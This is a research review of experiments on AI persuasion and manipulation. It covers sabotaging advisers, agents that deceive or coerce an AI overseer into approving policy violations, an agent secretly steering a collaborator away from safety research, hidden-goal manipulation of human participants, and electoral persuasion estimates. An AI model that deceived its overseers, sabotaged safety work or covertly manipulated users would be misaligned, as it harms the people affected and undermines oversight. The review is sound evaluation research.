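The adviser scores reflect both a model's ability to sabotage the player and its willingness to do so. Claude Sonnet 4 came last partly because it sometimes gave good advice when instructed to sabotage the player. GPT-5 tended to steer players into positions with no way out, which was the most effective trick, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 more often recommended slow routes that used up the player's moves.

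A later version of *Under the Influence* used more practical tasks: finding a safe download link, choosing between second-hand listings and deciding which piece of code to merge. Six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded 71% of the time alone, 91% with a helpful adviser and 31% with a malicious one.

The players failed even though they could recognise bad options. When they rated the possible outcomes, they gave an average of −0.47 to those that malicious advisers wanted and +0.54 to those that helpful advisers wanted. A procedure that used these ratings to screen advice raised success against malicious advisers by 36 percentage points, twice the gain from a simple warning. The malicious advisers' success is therefore probably due partly to the players' habit of deferring to advice, and not only to skill at manipulation.

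### Getting an AI overseer to say yes

The largest study of this kind, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), comes closest to a situation in which influence would bring power. In three of its five settings, one agent needs approval from another, the overseer, whose job is to enforce a policy. The overseer should always reject the request, which might be for a product feature that breaks data-protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departs from its registered plan. Each agent can send up to four messages, and the overseer can consult the policy before deciding.

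Smith and colleagues told the requesting agent to use one of three methods: deception, coercion, or argument without lies or threats. They call the last "persuasion", a narrower sense of the word than in this report. For coercion, they also gave the agent tools that could hurt the overseer or a named person, such as by filing a complaint about their performance. In a fourth setting, two personal assistants arranged a meeting for their users, and one tried to get its preferred time.

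| Method in the instructions | Rise in overseer approvals (percentage points) | Meetings at preferred time | Negotiations without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without such instructions, the assistant got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. Deception worked best in both kinds of setting. Argument and coercion also secured the preferred time for many meetings, but so many negotiations failed that the average result hardly improved.

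The rise in approvals somewhat overstates the messages' effect. Each comparison run ended at the overseer's first decision, but an agent told to influence the overseer could continue after a rejection. Some overseers may have changed their minds simply because they had to decide again.

The labels also describe what the agent was told to do better than what it did. The instructions for argument forbade fabrication, yet 57% of those conversations contained a claim that the documents contradicted, compared with 3.5% of the comparison runs. These false claims are some of the better evidence about propensity in these studies, since nobody asked for them and the agent could have proceeded honestly. Some could be mistakes, which are more likely in longer conversations. When Smith and colleagues excluded the conversations with contradicted claims, the effect of argument was still 17.7 points, so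 honest argument also seems to work on overseers.

Threats were much less effective. Kimi K2.6 made them in 98% of its conversations under the coercion instructions and got approval in 18% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 got approval equally often while almost never threatening an overseer. When overseers approved a request after a threat, none cited the threat as a reason. When they refused, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and usually said it had no bearing on the decision. False statements about the facts gave overseers no comparable sign of manipulation, so an overseer that resists threats well could still be easy to deceive.

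In the fifth setting, two AI agents worked on a safety problem and shared a forum, and one had secret instructions to steer the other towards an unproductive line of work. On average, the instructions made the other agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction. The increase was more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to steer a copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 had little effect. An AI that could do this to its colleagues could weaken research meant to keep it under control, without needing a human's agreement. But the experimenters again supplied the motive, and the target had less reason to be wary of a collaborator than an overseer has to be wary of an applicant.

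### How much depends on the target

All these scores depend on both the model exerting influence and the model it targets. In the Sokoban study, the same five advisers made Grok 4 Fast fail 76% of the puzzles that counted, but GPT-5 only 12%. Testing the advisers on Grok 4 Fast alone would therefore have made them seem much better at manipulation than testing them on GPT-5 alone.

Changing the target can even reverse a test's result. In the scheduling test, instructions to argue made the assistant's result worse in five of six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, but improved it in seven of the twelve pairings with the other two targets, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. The results were worse with Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it tended to offer a compromise time, which the other assistant often turned down, leaving both with no meeting.

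The Turkey experiment is especially exposed to this problem because Mistral-Small played every counterpart. Mistral-Small responded better to lies and apologies than to reasons, but Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models might respond differently. In one game from their transcripts, Kimi K2, playing France, bullied a weak model into withdrawing its troops and then invaded it anyway. In another, against o3, Kimi K2 surrendered Constantinople although it could have defended the city. While being eliminated, it offered o3 intelligence about a third power. The two games were selected as examples and had different board positions, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

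A weak target also hides differences between persuaders, because if it gives in to everyone, mediocre and excellent persuaders both score close to 100%. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several targets, including at least one that resists most attempts, and reporting the results for each separately. To compare a score from 2025 with one from 2026, they also need to retest the earlier persuader against current targets.

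It is harder to tell whether AI targets can stand in for people. Some methods that work on models clearly don't work on people. The fake administrator's command worked on Mistral-Small because language models are built to follow instructions in text, and a human Diplomacy player would probably ignore it. But models are not always easier to influence. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, CICERO persuaded copies of itself less often than it persuaded people, although an ordinary language model may lack the strategic calculations that CICERO could use to check a suggestion.

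Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 against business-school students who had just taken a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60% of the joint gain when haggling over the price of a property. In a job negotiation with several issues, for which the students had received extra coaching, it took 46%, which was not reliably different from half. These results show that GPT-5 can compete with trained people in hard bargaining, but not that it deceived anyone.

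In some cases the AI counterpart is the real target, so the results don't need to carry over to people. If a company lets one model approve another's code, the overseer tests measure almost exactly what matters, apart from the artificial setting. They are at best a rough proxy for how a model would influence a human official who has to sign something. A direct check would have the same model make the same request to people and to other AIs. The job negotiation in *PieArena* could already be used for this comparison, since GPT-5 bargained over it with students and with other models.

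## Experiments in which people talk to an AI with a hidden goal

A model that influences other models easily may still fail with people, so several teams have tested models on people. They give a model a goal, let it talk to participants who don't know the goal, and record what those people believe or do afterwards. A comparison group has a different kind of conversation or reads something instead. The researchers reveal the hidden goal at the end.

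### Early tests with chatbots

Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests, published by Phuong and colleagues in 2024, included conversations in which a friendly chatbot pursued an aim it had not disclosed, such as getting the participant to follow a link. Another test measured whether a model could persuade people to donate money to charity. Both tests measured what people did rather than what opinions they stated, but following a link takes almost no effort, and people in a study can reasonably assume that the researchers won't send them anywhere dangerous.

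*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) describes a similar test with a shopping assistant. Participants learned about two products by talking to GPT-4, which asked about their preferences and steered them towards one of the two without saying so. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. Reversing the direction cancels out any preference people already had for one of the products.

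### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

The 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues is much larger, with nine experiments and 10,101 people. It covers public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Google DeepMind (2026) uses these experiments to test its own models for harmful manipulation.

The researchers assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions: Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro with only the hidden goal, and information cards with no AI. The cards were also one-sided, so the study measures how much more a conversation with the AI influenced people than one-sided reading did. It doesn't measure how far the AI moved people from the views they would have held with neither.

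Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, or read the cards, and gave their view again. Akbulut and colleagues used two measures of belief, depending on where a person started:

- **Flipped belief** applies to people who began on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal. They count if they crossed to its side.
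- **Strengthened belief** applies to people who began on the model's side or exactly at 50. They count if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60, with a model arguing for the policy, had to reach 80.

Each participant then had two chances to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaigning charity. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to discuss the plan with a financial adviser, and could stake a real bonus of about $1 on it, which they believed might double or halve. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to consult an adviser or could give up bonus money for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants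 learned this only afterwards.

The results are odds ratios comparing each AI condition with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only the goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
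| Signed petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Odds ratios are easy to misread. The largest one, 4.76, does not mean that the AI made people 4.76 times as likely to change. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance experiments, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the manipulating model and 328 did not. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not:

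odds ratio = (316/328) / (99/489) ≈ 0.963 / 0.202 ≈ 4.76

Belief grew stronger in 49.1% of people with the AI, compared with 16.8% with the cards. The AI therefore strengthened the belief of about 32 more people in every 100, a large effect but slightly less than a threefold increase.

The effects on what people did were much smaller. About 40% of participants signed a petition that matched the manipulating model's goal, compared with 34% after reading the cards. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, which could be chance. In finance, 62% staked their bonus, compared with 52% after the cards. Neither requests for advice in finance or health nor spending on supplements clearly increased.

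Even the increase in staked bonuses is hard to interpret. Participants staked the money on whatever plan they had chosen, and the published description of the measure includes no requirement that the plan match the model's goal. A person who ignored the fund the AI promoted but felt well informed afterward might therefore count as a success.

### Why the effect looked strong in finance and weak in health

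Much of the difference between finance and health comes from how well the cards worked. The manipulating model did worst in finance, where 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief after a conversation with it, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. But the cards strengthened belief in only 17% of people in finance and 58% in health, so the AI had far more room to improve on them in finance.

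Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave the views of market analysts. People may have found the reviews more convincing. But the cards don't explain the whole difference, because even before any comparison with them, the manipulating model flipped more of the people who started on the opposite side in finance (65%) than in health (55%).

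In health, the model that had only a goal strengthened the beliefs of a smaller share of participants than the cards did (50% against 58%). Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable there than in the other two subjects. The researchers suspect that safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A different model, or the same one with different safeguards, might therefore get quite different results.

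Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less than British and American participants did in the policy and health experiments, but committed to action more often. This comparison pools the AI conditions with the cards, so the differences may have little to do with AI. They still show that belief and action can change separately, as in the British petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

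### More manipulation without more influence

The policy experiments are the best test of whether manipulative tactics work, because the researchers counted tactics only there. Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of responses with manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but none of the four outcomes differed detectably between the two AI conditions. The model told to manipulate got signatures from 40.3% of participants, compared with 38.8% for the model without those instructions.

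Across all three subjects, nine of the 12 comparisons between the two AI conditions showed no significant difference. The manipulating model did better in the other three (strengthened belief in finance and both belief measures in health). Manipulative tactics may help in some settings, but counting them is a poor way to measure a model's influence. Most of the persuasion in the policy experiments probably came from ordinary argument, or from something the list of eight tactics leaves out, such as presenting only one side of the evidence.

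Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear tended to produce less change, while those in which it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on people's sources of information tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

The counts are also uncertain because another language model made them. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Such errors could hide a weak link between a tactic and its effect. They can't explain why the two AI conditions had such similar results, because that comparison depends on random assignment and doesn't use the counts.

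*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller experiment with similar results. In it, 233 people discussed imaginary financial and emotional problems with an AI. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the AI tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a set of manipulation techniques from psychology.

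In the emotional problems, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option when the AI had only the hidden goal, compared with 41.5% when it also had the techniques and 12.8% with the helpful AI. In the financial problems, both manipulative versions produced harmful shifts about 60% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the helpful AI, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are well below 60%.

The techniques may even have made people more suspicious of the AI. In their comments on the financial problems, 13.2% of people who talked to the AI with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those who talked to the AI that also used the techniques.

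Manipulation looks more powerful when a manipulative AI is compared with a helpful AI than when it is compared with no AI. The helpful AI moved people to the best financial option 31.7% of the time, so part of the gap reflects good advice that people who talked to the manipulative AI didn't get. But a helpful AI may be the right comparison for someone who would otherwise have used an honest assistant.

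### Predicting who will be influenced

Software that could estimate from a transcript how much a person's beliefs had changed would let developers test models without recruiting thousands of people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 1,035 participants, who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most of the conversations, the model had a hidden incentive. For example, a participant who asked whether to start investing might get a model with a commercial motive. Before and after the conversation, that participant rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

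Participants' ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale. That figure counts moves in both directions, so it overstates how far the model pulled people towards its goal. But harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief.

Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with methods from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion, producing nine scores. Eight had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, correlated only weakly with belief change (0.14). The amount of manipulative language that software detects in a transcript is therefore a poor guide to whether the conversation changed someone's mind.

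Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read the transcript and the person's first rating, then predicted the second. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding each participant's personality and background made little difference.

These correlations have limited practical use. The best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14.3 points on average, while always guessing that the person would not change would have been wrong by 15.7 points. Llama 3.1 70B did worse than that guess, with an average error of 16.6 points. Transcripts contain some information about who changed, but for now they can't replace asking the people themselves.

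### Steering people to a product

Most of these experiments measured beliefs or hypothetical choices, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

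| How people chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

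The last column is the average share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. People who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

Active promotion had a large effect, while putting the sponsored books first did very little. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, open promotion added 34 percentage points and concealed promotion added 14. An AI that had to avoid being caught would have given up more than half of its influence.

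Labels and a warning reduced sales of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. This doesn't show that people can't resist an AI whose motives they know, because the sponsored books were selected at random. A promoted book could be a good choice, so customers had little reason to avoid it. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

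### Warning people during the conversation

Warnings had a much larger effect in an experiment where the AI's goal was harmful. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, a chat interface that exposes manipulation during the conversation. After the AI's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labels suspect replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can click a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive it may serve.

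In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a model that was secretly pushing a harmful belief. People moved an average of 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People's trust that the AI had good intentions also fell, from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

The 15.3 points are not an estimate of the typical effect, because Smith and colleagues used eight statements that had produced especially large shifts in an earlier study by Shen and colleagues, then offered each person the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest. This was sensible, because an interface can only reduce influence that exists. But an AI that needs a particular person to act can't choose the subject on which that person is easiest to persuade.

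It is also unclear which part of DISARM caused the effect. Users learned that the AI might be manipulating them, which tactics it was using and what its goal was, so the general warning alone could account for much of the effect. Some people may also have reported less change because they didn't want to admit that a chatbot they knew was manipulative had influenced them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a better way to separate these explanations. In one of its studies, some participants saw a general warning, others also learned the model's specific motives, and a third group saw neither.

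Even when they could see the labels, people confronted the AI about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They challenged the content of what it had written in 28.4% and didn't push back at all in 40.5%. People who pushed back less often tended to move further towards the AI's goal, but this doesn't show that pushing back protected anyone.

DISARM would be hard to use in practice because its interface read the tactic that the manipulative model planned before each reply, and a real manipulator would not reveal its plans. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The 78% reduction therefore shows what accurate warnings might achieve if somebody could produce them.

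### Competing with paid human persuaders

An AI's influence is more worrying if it exceeds that of a motivated person. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in an online quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders argued for. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

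| Persuader | Quiz takers who chose the answer it argued for | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Person, arguing for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Person, arguing for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

The middle column exaggerates the persuaders' success, since people who worked alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong. The drop in correct answers is a better measure of deception. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human persuaders. Claude was also better than humans at helping people when it argued for the truth, though by a smaller margin.

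These results are stronger evidence of a capacity to deceive than most of the others here, because quiz takers had reasons to resist. They lost money by believing a false answer, and the researchers had told them that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. But they still chose the right answer more often than not, so outperforming human persuaders does not mean an AI can persuade everyone of any claim.

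A second study found that DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than human persuaders had, but was no better at arguing for the truth. Both models are now old, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were less willing to follow Claude's advice afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Human persuaders saw no such drop in the same situation. An AI that repeatedly deceives the same person may therefore lose credibility, especially on subjects that person knows well.

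However, people don't always learn to distrust a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five difficult questions with an AI adviser. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a reliable adviser 67% of the time and one that was always wrong only 21% of the time. When the researchers withheld the answers, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better (38%).

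The two studies' results are consistent if people lose trust only when they can tell that the AI is wrong. In the quiz, some people knew an answer well enough to notice when Claude was wrong. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people usually found hard, so their participants needed someone else to point out the errors. A minister who takes advice on a complicated policy may be in a similar position, since the policy's effects might not become clear for years.

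### Small stakes and assigned goals

The most that anyone could lose in these experiments was a few dollars. In a pilot for the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues offered people money in place of the book they had chosen. Almost everyone accepted $2, and about 35% kept the book when the offer was $1. The chatbot was therefore steering a choice that most people would have given up for $1, so its 61.2% success rate is poor evidence of how well it would steer someone whose job was at risk.

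Most participants also had little reason to resist. In Google DeepMind's finance experiments, the researchers had just invented the funds, so participants had no prior attachment to any of them, and choosing the wrong one didn't violate any duty.

For ethical reasons, researchers cannot simply raise the stakes. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary problems and screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), some participants talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory. Those it had deceived then had a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims. Such precautions are necessary, but because of them the experiments may underestimate the danger to vulnerable people, whom researchers leave out, and overestimate what an AI could do to a careful official with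 a lot to lose.

The success rates are also averages, so they don't give the chance of winning over any particular person. But the model had to work with whichever person the researchers gave it, so these experiments are closer to targeted manipulation than a general poll is.

Researchers assigned the hidden goal in all of these experiments, so the results are better evidence about misuse than about a model's own motives. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing a model without an assigned goal, in conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and another model playing the participant. Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of its responses when instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when given only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when asked simply to help the participant decide.

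Simulated participants seem to provoke more manipulation than real ones, since the first two figures are more than double those from the conversations with people. The 1.9% may include ordinary remarks that the software misclassified. But the steep drop suggests that most of the manipulation depended on the goal the researchers supplied.

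## Experiments on average attitude change across many people

Most research on AI persuasion uses a simpler design than the experiments with hidden goals. Researchers ask people for their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assign some of them to talk to an AI that argues for one side. The rest form a control group, which might chat with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then gives their opinion again. The population-level attitude shift is:

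shift = average final opinion of the persuaded group − average final opinion of the control group

If the two averages are 58 and 50, the AI moved opinion by 8 points. Some teams contact people again weeks or months later to see how much of the shift has lasted.

This design is very good at establishing cause. Random assignment makes two large groups nearly identical on average, so the day's news or second thoughts about the question should affect both equally. Thousands of people can take part because a conversation takes only about ten minutes.

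### Two large studies from 2025

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They told 19 models to argue for one side of 707 political issues. Attitudes shifted by an average of 9.4 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how talking to a bot that backed one of the two leading candidates affected people's support for the candidates before national elections in three countries. Participants knew the bot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The study mainly compared people who had talked to opposing bots. If one bot moves people two points towards Kamala Harris and the other moves them two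 points towards Donald Trump, the gap is four points.

| Election | People | Gap between opposing bots (points) | Gap when the bots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

In a smaller experiment, about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among those without a strong view, the gap between the two sides' bots was 22.7 points. Americans had probably heard far more about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, so the bots had less new information to give them about the candidates.

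More than a month after the US conversations, about a third of each person's immediate change in preference remained. This finding is uncertain, because when Lin and colleagues simply compared the two groups again, the remaining gap was about a quarter of the original and they could not distinguish it from zero.

### Facts, tailoring and model size

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. This fits the results of Lin and colleagues, whose bots lost more than half of their effect when they had to avoid facts.

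The models' claims did not have to be true to persuade people. About 81% were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to emphasise information. To test whether falsehoods themselves persuade people, the researchers told a Llama model to make information up. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

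Later evidence suggests that lying in these conversations brings little benefit and little risk of suspicion. In their 2026 contests between AI and skilled human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims was also barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's existing opinion, and in some cases details such as age and party, which added 0.4 points to a shift of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

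These results are evidence against the fear that a few personal details make a chatbot irresistible, but they are weaker evidence about targeted manipulation, because a model given a stranger's age and party has much less information about its target than an assistant that has read an official's email for a year.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers thought were the same size differed by 3.5 points.

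Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent users the reply it ranked highest. This raised the average attitude change produced by a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. So a persuasive AI doesn't necessarily need to be the largest model.

### Newer models and longer follow-ups

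*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, *The New York Times*, 2025) reported that a chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advert. That comparison relied on adverts from earlier experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two more directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot, a campaign advert or an unrelated video.

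The chatbots increased the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20.3 percentage points, about one and a half times the advert's 13.5. The advert lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns, so the advert may persuade more people per minute of voters' attention.

Across two experiments with 19,145 people, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so, so the advantage of a fact-heavy strategy may depend on the model.

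In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 points, while elite debaters moved them by 8.3 before coaching. The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to their message length and writing speed. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write, which might help it less in a meeting or a short email exchange.

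Among people the researchers contacted again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants in these studies were paid to take part, but a campaign has to get voters to reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes a consultant whose firm sent more than 3 million texts during the 2026 midterm campaign and got about 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. These figures do not show whether any of the conversations changed a vote.

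### From a shift in opinion to votes

To estimate what such a shift could do in an election, let N be the number of voters, r the share who talk to the AI and s the shift in points. Let l be the share of the shift that lasts until polling day, and v the share of the lasting shift that turns into votes. Then:

votes gained = N × r × (s/100) × l × v

Only some of these numbers come from experiments:

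- **Voters (N):** 1,000,000, assumed.
- **Reach (r):** 8%, assumed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, a newspaper report, cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. The example assumes that the same share of voters all talk to bots favouring one candidate.
- **Shift (s):** 1.45 points. This is half of the 2.9-point gap in the US experiment, and assumes that the two bots pulled equally hard.
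- **Share that lasts (l):** 34%, as Lin and colleagues estimated after a month.
- **Share that becomes votes (v):** 50%, assumed. In the US experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris differed by 3.1 percentage points between the two groups, about as much as their preferences did. But David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, warned in AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

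The result is:

1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.0145 × 0.34 × 0.5 ≈ 197

The candidate gains about 200 votes in a million. If they all come from the rival, the margin moves by about 400 votes, or 0.04% of the total.

Other assumptions give very different answers. In the table below, the electorate is still assumed to be one million and v to be 50%. The 5-point shift is half the gap in Canada, again assuming that both bots had equally large effects.

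| Scenario | Reach (assumed) | Shift | Share that lasts | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text campaign a month before the vote | 1.2% | 1.45 | 34% | 30 |
| Chatbot users a month before | 8% | 1.45 | 34% | 200 |
| Chatbot users on the last day | 8% | 1.45 | 100% (assumed) | 580 |
| Same, with the larger shift | 8% | 5 | 100% (assumed) | 2,000 |
| Every voter, a month before | 100% | 5 | 34% (assumed to match the US) | 8,500 |

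All of these estimates leave out the other side's efforts. If both candidates had equally persuasive bots with equal reach, most of the gains would cancel out. The estimates also leave out turnout and repeated conversations, which could make the true effect larger.

### Who moved and what they did

Lin and colleagues also reported that, in the US, the bots mainly changed the preferences of people who opposed the bots' candidate. Among people who already supported the candidate, the bots raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points.

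Counting everyone who changed their intended vote can exaggerate the AI's influence. According to AFP, about one person in 25 did so in the US experiment, as did roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. But support for Harris rose by only 2.1 percentage points when the bot promoted her, and support for Trump rose by only 1.4 points when it promoted him. Some people presumably moved away from the candidate the bot was promoting.

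Researchers could learn more by reporting how many people changed their attitudes by a large amount. Suppose 8% of the persuaded group moved at least 30 points towards the AI's position, compared with 3% of the control group (both figures are invented). The conversation must then have caused at least five in every 100 people to move that far when they otherwise would not have. The researchers still could not identify those people, so the result would be little help to an AI that needed one particular official's approval.

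In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Changes in attitude were a poor guide to action. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, whereas signing rose mainly among supporters.

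### How small shifts could bring power

Even so, a small average effect can decide who governs. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. At 200 votes per million, the second scenario in the table would have given his opponent about 1,200 more votes. Average effects therefore matter even when the concern is influence over the few people with authority, because elections often determine who those people are.

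A popular assistant may also reach voters much more easily than a campaign can, since they come to it for help. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It responded that it should not tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates using his own criteria.

Asharq Al-Awsat describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users shortly before the 2026 midterms, in which 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were biased, so these figures show that the chatbots had an opportunity to influence voters, not that they tried to.

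Whoever controlled such an assistant could slant millions of answers slightly in the same direction, with no rival bot to argue back. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use people's reliance on AI in this way. As in the experiments with hidden goals, researchers chose which side the models argued for, so the results are evidence about misuse more than about the models' own motives.

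Repeated conversations might also change attitudes much more than the single conversations in most experiments. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one campaign advert is a tiny part of a person's lifetime exposure to politics, so adverts could have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. Whether the effects of conversations with AI add up in this way is unknown. If they do, the fading that researchers see in the effect of one conversation would matter less for someone who talks to the same assistant every week.

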